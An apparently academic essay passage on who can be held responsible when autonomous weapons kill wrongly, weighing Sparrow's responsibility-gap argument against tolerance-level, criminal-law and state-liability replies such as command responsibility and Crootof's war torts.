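Human Rights Watch had less success at the UN talks on autonomous weapons. In January, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked for its two prohibitions and for the return of a deleted passage requiring the weapons' effects to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using them. The experts' final report in September left out those requirements. Human Rights Watch (2026) complained that Russia, the United States and other states had weakened the text, but still considered it good enough to start negotiations. Before the November conference, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, listed the "erosion of accountability" alongside dangers such as unlawful killings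 and algorithmic bias. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reported that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference could act only by consensus.

The campaign for a treaty no longer depends solely on the responsibility gap. Showing that commanders can always fairly be held responsible for what these weapons do would refute Sparrow's argument, but it would not answer the objections about dignity and error.

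### Simpson and Müller on tolerable failure

The strongest reply to Sparrow is *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller 2015). Like Sparrow, Simpson and Müller accept that an army may not violate some people's rights merely because fewer people would die overall. But they deny that someone must be to blame for every wrongful death. In their view, what matters is whether the weapons distribute risk fairly.

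They think responsibility gaps can exist, and give the example of James Bulger, a British toddler whom two ten-year-old boys murdered in 1993. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully responsible for it. But they find no such gap in the case of child soldiers. When children in the Lord's Resistance Army killed people in Uganda and neighbouring countries, its leader, Joseph Kony, was responsible, together with the adults who helped him arm them. It is negligent to give dangerous tools to someone who lacks the competence to use them, just as it is negligent to let a learner driver take a car out alone. The same applies to a nearly autonomous robot, so those who deploy it are responsible for its unjust killings.

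Simpson and Müller's second step concerns machines that simply fail. Their example is a bridge designed to last a hundred years and carry vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, they are to blame, and probably the inspector is too. But if a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years sweeps the bridge away, nobody is at fault for the deaths, because making it strong enough to survive would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the *tolerance level*. It depends on how much harm a failure would do, who would suffer it, and how valuable the bridge is.

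A single case cannot show whether a drug has met the standard. Suppose the standard allows an anti-malarial drug to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in a thousand. If one traveller hallucinates, someone must count the other patients to find out whether the drug is acceptable. The company is still responsible in the sense that it knowingly sells a product that can do harm, and it may owe the traveller compensation. But it is not blameworthy if the drug meets the standard and is worth having overall.

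Similarly, governments would set the tolerance level for robots, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the robots only in approved conditions. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. But if the tolerance level allowed a robot to attack, say, one civilian for every hundred combatants, nobody would be to blame for those civilian deaths.

That sounds callous, and Simpson and Müller consider the objection that no such deaths are tolerable. The civilians have not agreed to the risk, and robots seem to shift danger from one country's soldiers onto another country's civilians. To test this, they compare ways of protecting 20 million people, building on an example by the philosopher James Lenman:

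| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Sacrifice of a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| Larger equal reduction | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

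Sacrificing a minority saves more lives than the first equal reduction, but it seems wrong because a million people face five times their original risk for the benefit of others. The unequal reduction avoids this fault because it makes everyone safer. The larger equal reduction would be fairer still, but it cannot be achieved with robots, because they necessarily take their own side's soldiers out of danger.

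Whether robots resemble the unequal reduction depends on the baseline. Simpson and Müller compare the robots with human armies, since the alternative to a war with robots is usually a war without them. Let *r*₁ be the civilians' risk of unjust death when only human beings fight, and *r*₂ their risk when the force includes robots. The robots are acceptable in this respect only if

*r*₂ < *r*₁

and only if *r*₂ is as low as is technically feasible. They compare this to a council that builds a dam above a village. The dam might burst, which is a new danger, but the villagers still benefit if it drowns fewer people than the floods would have. Simpson and Müller thought that robots were most likely to pass the test in places with few civilians, such as under water or in air-to-air combat. They recommended testing, inspection and licensing, and summed up their position as "Regulate; don't ban".

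Under the proposal, engineers who build below the standard and officers who ignore the limits could still be punished. Simpson and Müller concede that the law might demand perfect reliability even where morality does not, because this could give people a strong incentive to prevent unjust deaths.

### What a defender of Sparrow can answer

The comparison with Kony is less damaging to Sparrow's argument than it seems. Kony is to blame because arming children was wrong. If deploying a nearly autonomous robot is negligent in the same way, then armies should not deploy it, as Sparrow concluded. If it is not negligent, because the robot has performed better than human soldiers in every test, then the comparison does not show who is to blame when the robot bombs prisoners. Simpson and Müller then have to rely on the claim that some wrongful deaths are tolerable.

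A defender can add that the bridge is a poor model for Sparrow's aircraft, because a bridge does not decide to harm anyone. Simpson and Müller say that the gap they describe arises with less autonomous machines than Sparrow's, ones that cannot choose their own ends. For those machines, however, the tolerance level seems the better tool, because a wrongful strike by a drone that misread an image looks more like a drug's side effect than like a murder.

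Even someone who accepts Simpson and Müller's test faces a further problem, because a lower average risk can hide a higher risk to a minority. Human Rights Watch describes an experiment with an AI model of a kind that a weapon might use. The model would have used force against a person moving backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards, and additional data only increased its confidence. A robot with this fault could halve the risk for most civilians while raising it for disabled people. It would satisfy *r*₂ < *r*₁ on average, but it would resemble the policy that Simpson and Müller reject. The test therefore has to hold for each group of civilians, which is much harder to establish.

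The licensing that Simpson and Müller want also depends on reliable measurements of risk. Drug companies can count side effects in trials, but armies cannot stage a war to test a weapon. Human Rights Watch argues in its June briefing that simulations and field tests give only a partial picture of how AI systems fail, and that data from one conflict may be a poor guide to another.

Robots could also make wars more frequent. If they halved civilian deaths in each campaign but made governments three times as likely to start one, total civilian deaths would rise by half. Simpson and Müller call this objection serious. They say their two conditions are necessary for the just use of robots but do not settle whether using them is permissible overall.

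None of this addresses Sparrow's deepest reason, that the dead and their relatives are owed an answer. A widow cannot learn from a falling death rate who decided to kill her husband. But on Simpson and Müller's account, a company can be responsible for its product's side effects without being to blame for them, and a defence ministry could likewise accept responsibility, explain its decision to use the robot and compensate her. Whether this is enough depends on what "responsible" means. Sparrow tied moral responsibility to deserving blame and punishment, so the ministry's answer would not count for him, though it may satisfy someone who wants only an explanation and an admission of responsibility.

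Sparrow later put more weight on respect. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he conceded that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings was stronger than critics had acknowledged, but argued that killing by robot fails to respect the enemy's humanity. The strongest form of this argument requires us to regard the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only a means by which officers kill, whether using it is disrespectful depends largely on convention, though Sparrow thought even this was enough to justify a prohibition.

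Simpson and Müller had already pointed out that conventions change. Hardly anyone now thinks artillery is a disrespectful way to kill, and Simpson and Müller expected people to become just as used to robots. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response in the same journal, argues more directly that killing with autonomous weapons is no more disrespectful than killing with accepted ones. A soldier killed by a cruise missile from hundreds of kilometres away does not seem to have received more respect than one killed by a robot, so the objection from respect looks weaker than the objection from risk.

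### Whether the argument reaches today's machines

Sparrow's argument applies to machines that act on reasons of their own, revise their beliefs and learn from experience. He excluded the weapons that existed in 2007. He described some of them as autonomous, including a cruise missile that could choose a target once it reached its area of operations, but he thought they raised no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. In 2016 he described a spectrum from anti-personnel mines to human beings, and wrote that questions about responsibility begin to arise towards the human end.

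Reports differ on how much control people have over current weapons. WGCU stated in November 2026 that people still remotely controlled the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that in many drones in Ukraine, AI takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* cites *New York Times* reporting that Russia is testing and deploying drones that identify and strike targets without a person making the final decision. One of these drones hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July and killed three civilians. Public information often does not show how far people were involved in a particular attack, as Anews notes, so all three descriptions may be true of different drones.

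Even the Russian drones, as these reports describe them, are much simpler than Sparrow's aircraft. They search for objects that match a type of target, and nothing suggests that they consider the burden of keeping prisoners or want revenge. By Sparrow's standard, an officer who launches one over a city is like an officer who fires artillery at it, and can fairly be held responsible for what happened at the petrol station. Sparrow's argument therefore does not apply to these weapons, but Human Rights Watch's does. It depends on whether any human intended or foresaw the deaths, and a fairly simple machine can kill people whom nobody meant to attack.

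Sparrow recognised that requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid his problem, but he did not expect the requirement to last. Combat may become too fast for human reactions, and an enemy can jam the radio link between a machine and its operator. Once one state has weapons that need no approval, its rivals have a strong incentive to build them too. The reports from Ukraine suggest that he was right about the pressure to remove human approval, although the machines there are much less sophisticated than the ones he had in mind.

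Sparrow also briefly considered fighter pilots who rely on a computer to tell friend from foe and have no time to check it. He wondered whether we could still hold the pilot responsible if the computer was wrong. This problem has become more relevant than his main argument. Human Rights Watch cites reports that US forces used Palantir's Maven system, together with Anthropic's Claude, to identify priority targets in Iran in 2026. It also cites an investigation by *+972 Magazine*, which found that Israeli intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person whom the Lavender system had proposed as a target in Gaza.

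An officer who has 20 seconds to check a target may not deserve much blame for a mistake, but the people who decided that 20 seconds was enough may be to blame. Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot use lack of time as an excuse if it chose software that shortens the time for checking targets. If that is right, the people who set the time limit are at fault in such cases.

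## The view that commanders and operators can already be punished

Many military lawyers regard an autonomous weapon as a tool and hold that whoever launches it is responsible for what it does, even when the machine chose the target. If they are right, Sparrow and Human Rights Watch have exaggerated the gap in responsibility, because existing law provides a sanction and a person to punish.

### The weapon as a tool

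Before an autonomous weapon fires, people program it, approve it for use, and choose when and where to release it. Suppose an officer sends a drone that cannot tell fighters from civilians into a village where both are present. Although the drone selects the victims, the officer has carried out an indiscriminate attack, which can be a war crime. A superior who ordered the attack, or who knew about the plan and did nothing to stop it, can also be guilty.

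Ohlin (2016) cites the military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher in *The Combatant's Stance*. They accept that the law might prohibit some autonomous weapons altogether, but argue that the others are unlawful only when someone uses them in a way that breaks the rules on attacks.

Schieman defends a similar position on moral grounds in *The Soldier's Share* (2023). The soldier's share is the part of the responsibility for a killing that normally falls on the soldier who carries it out. Sparrow thought nobody would bear it if a machine did the killing. Schieman replies that an autonomous weapon can cause wrongful deaths but cannot deserve praise or blame, so it is a sophisticated tool, and responsibility for using it works much as it does for existing smart weapons. He expects more intelligent weapons to be harder to manage, but thinks shared responsibility and command responsibility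 are enough to determine who is to blame. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also turns to the military chain of command to determine who is responsible.

Governments that oppose a new treaty tend to rely on this view. Since 2012 the US Defense Department has required everyone who authorises, directs or operates autonomous weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. A non-binding international declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023, contains similar wording. According to *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, appropriate care means making conscious decisions that fit the context, taking account of how the system works, the user's training on it, the target and its surroundings, and the law. But whether a careless commander can go to prison depends on criminal law,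 which neither document changes.

Marco Sassòli, another lawyer whom Ohlin cites, compares the commander of a robot with a commander who tells a pilot to bomb a military headquarters that turns out to be a kindergarten. He thinks it equally fair to hold either accountable. The comparison is apt, but it also shows the limits of the view, because whether the pilot's commander committed a crime depends on what he believed about the building. An honest, reasonable mistake is not a crime. Investigators who treat the weapon as a tool therefore know whom to question, but not whether that person is guilty.

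### Committing a crime through a machine

Sparrow objected to the comparison with ordinary weapons because a machine that chooses its own targets comes between the officer and the killing. Criminal lawyers have long dealt with a similar problem in which the intermediary is a person.

Ohlin traces their answer to trials after the Second World War. In 1944 German forces shot down an American bomber over the island of Borkum and forced the surviving crew to march through the streets, where soldiers and civilians beat them. At the end of the march the airmen were murdered. The prosecutor could not establish what harm each attacker had done, so he described them all as cogs in a wheel that could not turn without every one of them. When Israel tried Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, the court found that he had driven the machine and was not a mere cog in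 it.

The German jurist Claus Roxin turned the metaphor of an organisation as a machine into a legal doctrine. Under his doctrine, a leader can commit a crime through an organisation if it carries out his orders as a matter of course and its members are replaceable. Ohlin argues that a real machine meets both conditions at least as well as a bureaucracy does. An autonomous weapon's discretion is no obstacle, because bureaucracies also have discretion over how they carry out their orders. The leader controls the crime by deciding whether it will happen, and he can leave the details to others.

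Many countries once held people liable for crimes committed through an intermediary only if the intermediary was innocent. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, gives the example of a woman who mixes poison with sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dropped the requirement of innocence in 1988. Article 25 of the Rome Statute likewise covers someone who commits a crime through another person, "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". Ohlin concludes that courts can convict a commander without first deciding whether his weapon is a moral agent. Enemy soldiers may have to attribute beliefs and aims to a sophisticated weapon to predict its next move, which Ohlin calls the combatant's stance, but this does not affect the commander's guilt.

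A drone's independence does not excuse its commander, whether or not the drone counts as "another person" under Roxin's doctrine. If it is only a thing, the commander has used a weapon, and prosecutors do not need the doctrine.

A more serious limitation is that the doctrine fits today's weapons poorly. Danaher reports that the legal scholar Neha Jain distinguishes two meanings of autonomy. A robot with *strong autonomy* acts for reasons of its own. A robot with *emergent autonomy* behaves in ways that depend on unpredictable sensor data and on the probabilistic reasoning it uses to learn and correct errors. If a strongly autonomous robot cannot bear responsibility itself, it resembles the boy with the sugar, and its commander is guilty if he intended its act or knew it would happen. Today's weapons are much closer to emergent autonomy, and a commander whose drone hits a bus usually wanted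 it to hit a tank, so he lacks the intent that the woman had when she set out to kill her husband.

### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

The commander's state of mind therefore matters more than the machine's internal state. Article 30 of the Rome Statute makes intent and knowledge the International Criminal Court's default requirement, whereas the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires that the attacker acted "wilfully". The table, which draws on Bo and colleagues, applies both treaties to an officer whose drone hits a market.

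| State of mind | Example | Rome Statute | 1977 protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | He programs the drone to hit the market | Enough | Enough |
| Indirect intent | He sends it to a nearby depot, virtually certain that it will hit the market | Enough | Enough |
| Recklessness | He realises that it may hit the market and takes the risk without good reason | Disputed, and many scholars say it is not enough | Enough, according to the ICRC and international tribunals |
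| Negligence | He never thinks to ask whether there is a market nearby | Not enough | Not enough |

In each case the attack must also meet the other parts of the definition of a war crime. The dispute over recklessness comes partly from different legal traditions. Lawyers in continental Europe recognise a state of mind called *dolus eventualis*, in which someone foresees a harm and accepts it. They class it as a kind of intent, so some of them read it into Article 30. Lawyers trained in the English tradition usually treat recklessness as less than intent.

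As a result, the same officer could be guilty under the protocol and innocent under the Rome Statute. The reverse is also possible, because an unlawful attack is a war crime under the protocol only if it causes death or injury, while the Rome Statute makes it a crime to direct an attack at civilians even if nobody is hurt. Under the protocol, the prosecution therefore has to prove what caused the death or injury, which may be difficult if nobody can reconstruct why the weapon fired.

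Ohlin expects recklessness to be much more common than deliberate misuse. He thinks international law deals with it badly because there is no international equivalent of manslaughter. A court that accepts recklessness as sufficient for guilt would have to convict a reckless commander of the same crime as one who deliberately killed civilians. Ohlin considers this unfair even if the reckless commander gets a shorter sentence, since the name of an offence should reflect how blameworthy the offender is.

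He considers convicting the reckless commander as an accomplice, but an accomplice has to help someone who commits the crime, and here that could only be the machine. He therefore prefers a new, lesser offence of recklessly committing an international crime, although he doubts that the member states of the International Criminal Court would adopt one. A lesser offence might also deter better than the present law, because judges who hesitate to call a careless officer a war criminal may be more willing to convict him of it.

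Lawyers also disagree about how much a user has to understand. According to Bo and colleagues, some want commanders to have detailed technical knowledge of the weapon, while others think they only need to know what effects it will have in a particular attack. A commander cannot check everything, so he may assume that the people who built and tested the weapon acted in good faith. States that have joined the protocol must review whether a new weapon's use would be lawful before they field it, and they can include the results in its manual. If a commander then uses the weapon in conditions that the manual rules out, prosecutors can treat this as evidence of what he knew or intended.

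The manual also protects a commander who follows it. If the manual is wrong, the fault may lie with the engineers who wrote or tested the software, but the Rome Statute covers people who assist a crime only if they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An engineer who rushed the tests to meet a deadline had no such purpose.

Failing to verify a target breaches the law of war but is not in itself a war crime. A court can at most use it as evidence that the attacker meant to hit civilians. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, adds that prosecutors may be unable to prove any guilty state of mind once machines act too fast for effective human supervision. He warns that stretching criminal law to cover such cases would be unfair to the accused. He would rather see weapons designed so that humans and machines work as a team, which he thinks would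 reduce crimes and make it easier to identify who is responsible for those that still occur.

### Whether a machine can be a subordinate

Command responsibility seems to avoid these problems of proof, because Article 28 of the Rome Statute allows a military commander to be found guilty if he should have known about his forces' crimes, even if he did not. Many lawyers therefore present it as the solution for autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch disagrees, because a commander may be unable to predict what a robot will do and cannot punish it afterwards.

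A more basic question is whether there is a criminal act at all. Some lawyers, including Jain, think a commander's relationship with an autonomous weapon resembles his relationship with a soldier. Others reply that a subordinate must have committed a chargeable offence, and a machine cannot have the necessary intent or knowledge. The text of the Rome Statute supports this second view, because Article 28 concerns crimes that a commander's forces have committed, and the court can try only human beings. In 2019 governments in the UN expert group also agreed that people should not treat these weapons as human.

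Christopher Toscano, whom Ohlin quotes, defends existing law. He concedes that a weapon is not strictly a subordinate, but argues that a commander has effective control over it, as he does over other military equipment. Sassòli thinks the commander is directly responsible for what his weapon does, so prosecutors do not need Article 28. This reply is more convincing, but if the commander is on trial for his own attack, the prosecution must prove his intent or knowledge, whereas under Article 28 it is enough that he should have known.

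Some lawyers have proposed a test for effective control over a machine. According to Bo and colleagues, a commander would have such control if he could monitor the weapon constantly, correct its instructions and call off the attack. An awkward consequence is that a commander who launches a weapon he cannot recall would have less control over it, and therefore less liability, than one who keeps watch.

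Article 28 works best where a human subordinate launches the weapon. If a lieutenant deliberately sends drones to attack a village, and his colonel should have known about the plan and could have stopped it, the colonel can be guilty. But if the lieutenant was only careless, he has committed no crime under the Rome Statute, so there was no crime for the colonel to prevent. The more demanding "should have known" standard covers what the colonel should have known about a crime, and doesn't make the lieutenant's carelessness a crime. Human Rights Watch's objection is therefore stronger than most replies to it suggest.

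Courts have also disagreed about what "should have known" means. In the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, the appeals judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a commander must have had information that put him on notice of his subordinates' offences. Knowing that there was some risk, however low, was not enough. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard to autonomous cyber weapons. It argues that knowing what a system could do is the kind of knowledge the judges found inadequate. A system that acts at machine speed may also give its commander no warning before the harm occurs.

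The International Criminal Court could expect more of commanders than the Yugoslav tribunal did, because Article 28 is broader than the tribunal's rule. Bo and colleagues report the view that a commander would be negligent if he knew an available software update would make his weapon more accurate and did not install it. In *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*, Oimann and Salatino (2024) consider the theory behind command responsibility sound and think it should remain available for military AI, but they have significant concerns about how it would work in practice.

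### Negligence

A negligent person fails to notice a risk that a careful person in the same position would have noticed. Negligence is not enough for the war crime of attacking civilians under either treaty, but national law can be stricter. Some states punish certain war crimes even if the offender was only negligent. In others, failing to seek precise information about a target can be an administrative offence or a matter for military discipline. In the United States, ordinary laws on negligent killing could apply to some conduct in war. Lawful combatants have immunity for violence that complies with the law of war, so a prosecutor would first have to show that the attack violated that law.

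Proving negligence against the user of an autonomous weapon may still be difficult. Bo and colleagues point out that automation bias or a confusing display can keep a user from noticing a danger. The user could argue that any careful person would have missed it too. The people who chose the display or failed to train the user might then be at fault, though probably not guilty of a crime.

Danaher considers whether lawmakers could close the gap by extending Roxin's form of liability to reckless or negligent commanders. The result would depend largely on whose idea of a substantial risk the courts adopted, since a risk that horrifies civilians may be routine for a general. A reasonable commander also knows that any lethal weapon carries some risk. If knowing this were enough for guilt, armies might hesitate to develop or use autonomous weapons. Danaher notes that campaigners for a ban would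 welcome this, while others would regret losing weapons that might be safer than soldiers.

### A commander who launches a hundred drones

Suppose a commander launches 100 drones against enemy vehicles in a district with some civilian traffic. Tests in similar terrain have shown that each drone has a 2% chance of striking civilians instead. The expected number of wrongful strikes is 100 × 0.02 = 2. If the drones' errors are independent of one another, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is

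1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

If a drone then hits a bus, the commander's lawyer will correctly say that the commander knew of only a 2% risk, and the prosecutor will correctly say that the commander was 87% sure that civilians would be struck. Danaher asks whether a reckless commander must have recognised the danger to a particular group of people, or only the general danger of civilian harm. The prosecutor has the better argument. A man who leaves a bomb in a crowded square does not know whom it will kill, but nobody would accept this as an excuse.

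However, 87% falls short of virtual certainty, and the figure depends heavily on the number of drones. With 300 equally accurate drones, the chance of at least one wrongful strike would be more than 99%. If ten commanders launched ten drones each, the chance would be only about 18% for each commander, although together they could expect two wrongful strikes. An army could therefore keep each officer's knowledge below the legal threshold by dividing the drones among more officers.

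The errors may not be independent either, because all the drones run the same software. In the extreme case, there would be a 2% chance that every drone failed and a 98% chance that none did. The expected number of wrongful strikes would still be two, but the chance of at least one would be only 2%. A commander who knows the average error rate may not know which of these situations he is in.

Even if the commander were certain that civilians would die, he would not necessarily be guilty of a crime, since armies often know that a lawful attack will kill some civilians. He aimed at military vehicles, so it would be hard to convict him of directing an attack at civilians. A charge of launching a disproportionate attack fits better, but under the Rome Statute the prosecution would have to show that he knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive in relation to the overall military advantage.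 Two wrongful strikes in an operation that destroys most of a hundred military vehicles would probably not meet that standard.

The commander may still have broken the law of war. If another available weapon could have done the same job with less danger to civilians and without much more risk to his own troops, he should have used it. But failing to do so is not a war crime in itself. If no better weapon was available, he took a known risk for a good reason, and he was probably not even reckless.

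Now suppose the error rate is 20%. The commander can expect 20 wrongful strikes, and the chance of none is about one in five billion. He is virtually certain that the attack will hit civilians, so the prosecution can prove knowledge under Article 30, at least for the operation as a whole. If he also knew that the toll would be clearly excessive, he is guilty of launching a disproportionate attack. A court might go further and treat the attack as indiscriminate, though neither treaty defines that crime precisely. A court that accepts recklessness could easily convict him.

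If nobody has tested the drones, the commander cannot know their error rate, and his ignorance protects him under Article 30. He is reckless only if he realised that untested drones might well hit civilians and launched them without good reason. Negligence fits this version best, because a careful officer would have asked for the test results. The people who approved the drones without adequate tests may also be at fault. The law gives the commander a poor incentive, because knowing less about the drones makes him safer from a war crimes charge.

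Finally, suppose the average error rate is 2%, but an engineer warns the commander that the drones mistake buses for troop carriers, and the commander knows that buses full of refugees are using the road that morning. The average then understates the risk of launching. If he launches anyway without a compelling reason, he is reckless. If the engineer showed him that the drones attack almost every bus they detect, he is virtually certain that they will attack the refugees, and Article 30 may cover him too.

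| Facts | Intent or knowledge | Recklessness, where a court accepts it | Negligence or discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested error rate of 2% | Probably not | Only if the risk was unjustified | Only if he overlooked a safer option |
| Error rate of 20% | Yes, if he also knew that the harm would be clearly excessive | Yes | Yes |
| No test data | No | Only if he realised the danger | Yes |
| Specific warning ignored | Yes, if it made the harm virtually certain | Yes | Yes |

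Command responsibility does not apply in these versions because the commander launched the drones himself. It could apply if a lieutenant had launched them after the engineer warned his colonel. The warning would put the colonel on notice, even by the standard in the Blaškić case. But the colonel would be guilty under Article 28 only if the lieutenant had committed a crime, for example by launching the drones when he too had read the warning and was virtually certain that they would hit the buses.

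The commander could also make matters worse after the launch by failing to stop the attack. If the first ten drones hit two buses, he knows much more than he did at the start, and he may still be able to recall the other ninety. Bo and colleagues explain that the law is unsettled on whether such a failure amounts to committing the crime. The states that drafted the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions, although the 1977 protocol requires its members to punish grave breaches that result from failing to act when there was a duty to do so. An army could close this gap by requiring a fresh order for each wave of drones, so that continuing the attack would itself be an act.

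### Whether dismissal would be enough

Existing criminal law covers commanders who use autonomous weapons to attack civilians or to launch attacks they know will cause clearly excessive harm. Whether it covers reckless commanders depends on the court and the country. Merely careless commanders often face no criminal charge, and the International Criminal Court cannot prosecute engineers who were careless but did not mean to assist a crime. Commanders who took proper care are rightly not guilty.

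Careless commanders can lose their jobs without being convicted of a crime. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that the debate over these weapons has neglected what she calls administrative accountability, meaning the inquiries, penalties and reforms that a military can use without a criminal trial. She describes such procedures in the United States, Canada, Australia and Britain. They suit autonomous weapons because they can deal with carelessness where a prosecutor cannot prove intent, and they can lead to changes in the organisation as well as penalties for individuals. Dickinson thinks setting up these procedures can create a group of experts inside the government who take the rules seriously and encourage others to follow them.

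A lighter penalty can deter as effectively as a heavier one if it is more likely. The officer who was tempted to skip a check faced a 0.1 chance of a punishment with a severity of 40, which is an expected penalty of 4. A 0.4 chance of dismissal, with a severity of 10, gives the same expected penalty. A board of inquiry could well be four times as likely to find her at fault, because it does not have to prove that she knew civilians would die. If responsible use needs sanctions as a deterrent, dismissal can therefore serve as one.

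Dismissal does less for the other purposes of punishment. A family may feel that an officer who ignored a clear warning deserves more than the loss of her career, and an unpublished internal inquiry does not publicly condemn what she did. Dismissal also cannot replace the trial that the Geneva Conventions require for a grave breach.

The biggest weakness is that the military decides whether to act. Dickinson acknowledges that administrative accountability depends on officials being willing to pursue it. Matthias's point about conflicting interests applies to them as much as to the officers they supervise. The generals who would have to dismiss the commander may have bought the drones, approved the 2% error rate and praised the operation, and a thorough inquiry could find them at fault too.

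## The view that states and companies should pay

An army that investigates its own officers may prefer to find no wrongdoing. But another government or the victims can claim damages, and the claim can succeed even if no officer deserves punishment. Several legal scholars therefore want the state that used the machine to bear the sanction for a wrongful killing, and some would also sanction the company that built it. They reject the premise that a sanction needs an identifiable person at fault, but they have to show that a payment can serve the purposes of punishment.

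### When a state is responsible for its weapons

A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty, provided the conduct can be attributed to it. The conduct of soldiers on duty counts as the state's own, even if they exceeded their orders. In 2022 the UN expert group on autonomous weapons confirmed that these rules cover wrongful acts involving such weapons.

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, tests the rules on an imagined gun that guards a military base. The gun looks for armed people near the base who seem hostile, for example because they ignore warnings. One night, villagers fleeing an attack approach with machetes they carry for protection. They keep walking despite lights and recorded warnings. In one version, the commander asks sentries to look, they confirm that the group seems hostile, and he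 authorises the gun to fire. In the other, the gun fires without anyone checking.

The state is responsible if nobody checked. The commander committed a breach by using the gun without doing everything feasible to verify its targets, and his conduct counts as the state's.

If the sentries did check, the answer is less clear. If nobody could have taken further precautions, the killing was an honest and reasonable mistake, and Pacholska thinks it defensible to say that such a mistake does not breach the rule against attacking civilians. In 2005 a commission settling claims between Eritrea and Ethiopia accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but found no evidence that Eritrea had intended this or otherwise acted unlawfully. Israel, New Zealand and the United States also judge attacks by what the commander believed or knew at the time. Other lawyers argue that the 1977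 protocol mentions wilfulness only when it defines the crime, so a mistaken attack still breaches the basic rule.

If Pacholska is right, a state may owe reparation when its gun fires by mistake without a human check, but nothing when a person checks first and makes the same mistake. This gap existed before military AI, but AI could widen it, because an officer who follows software that has been right a thousand times may well be making a reasonable mistake when the software is wrong.

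Pacholska also worries that the commander in the unchecked version could face disciplinary or even criminal charges, because his breach makes the state responsible. He could be charged even though the weapon had passed its legal review and he used it in conditions like those of the tests. She suggests treating a fully autonomous weapon as an agent of the state, which no court has yet done. The weapon's conduct would then count as the state's without anyone having to fault the commander.

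### Crootof's war torts

Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, proposed the name "war tort" for a serious violation of the law of war for which a state is responsible. A tort is a civil wrong, such as injuring someone by careless driving, for which the victim can claim damages. An act can be both a war tort and a war crime. Crootof complained that people now call almost every atrocity a war crime, which implies that someone is morally guilty of every serious violation. She imagined an autonomous patrol vessel that torpedoes a cruise ship although nobody intended this or acted recklessly.

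| | War crime | War tort |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious violation that someone commits intentionally or recklessly | A serious violation, whatever anyone intended |
| Who answers | An individual | The state that fielded the weapon |
| Main purpose | To prohibit and condemn | To regulate a useful but dangerous activity and compensate victims |
| Usual consequence | Prison | Compensation |
| Who could decide | National courts or the International Criminal Court | National courts or a new international tribunal |

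Crootof wants states to be strictly liable for harm caused by autonomous weapons, which means that a state pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. The state could defend itself by proving that the victim knowingly took an unreasonable risk. One of her reasons is that victims could almost never prove that a particular programmer or officer had been careless.

Her other reason is that strict liability can lead armies to use the weapons less often. Suppose that launching a drone saves an army $20,000 compared with the next-best way of hitting a target. But also suppose that, even with all reasonable care, one launch in ten kills a civilian, for whom the state would owe $250,000. Compensation would then average 0.1 × $250,000 = $25,000 per launch. If the state pays only for carelessness, a careful army pays nothing and launches the drone. Under strict liability, each launch costs more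 on average than it saves, so the army has a reason to use something else.

Crootof would prefer a treaty that requires states to let victims sue in their courts, even if this means giving up immunity. States could also take the more ambitious step of creating a special tribunal. The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, can hear a case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction. In 2016 only 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted it in general, and China, France, Russia and the United States had not. A victim's government may also have political reasons not to sue, and victims may lack the money to do so. Crootof therefore suggests independent lawyers, called International Representative Plaintiffs, who would choose cases and bring them on victims' behalf, much as prosecutors do.

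She sees some evidence that states might agree to this, because they already pay *ex gratia*, without admitting liability. The United States paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. But a government that pays voluntarily chooses the amount and concedes no liability, which may be why it is willing to pay. The United States also made such payments after its aircraft attacked a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz in 2015, an attack that many people consider an obvious violation.

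Another weakness of the proposal is that a war tort requires a violation. If an honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation, strict liability does not apply to it, and the victims of the most careful armies would receive no compensation.

### Mauri's "killer pays" treaty

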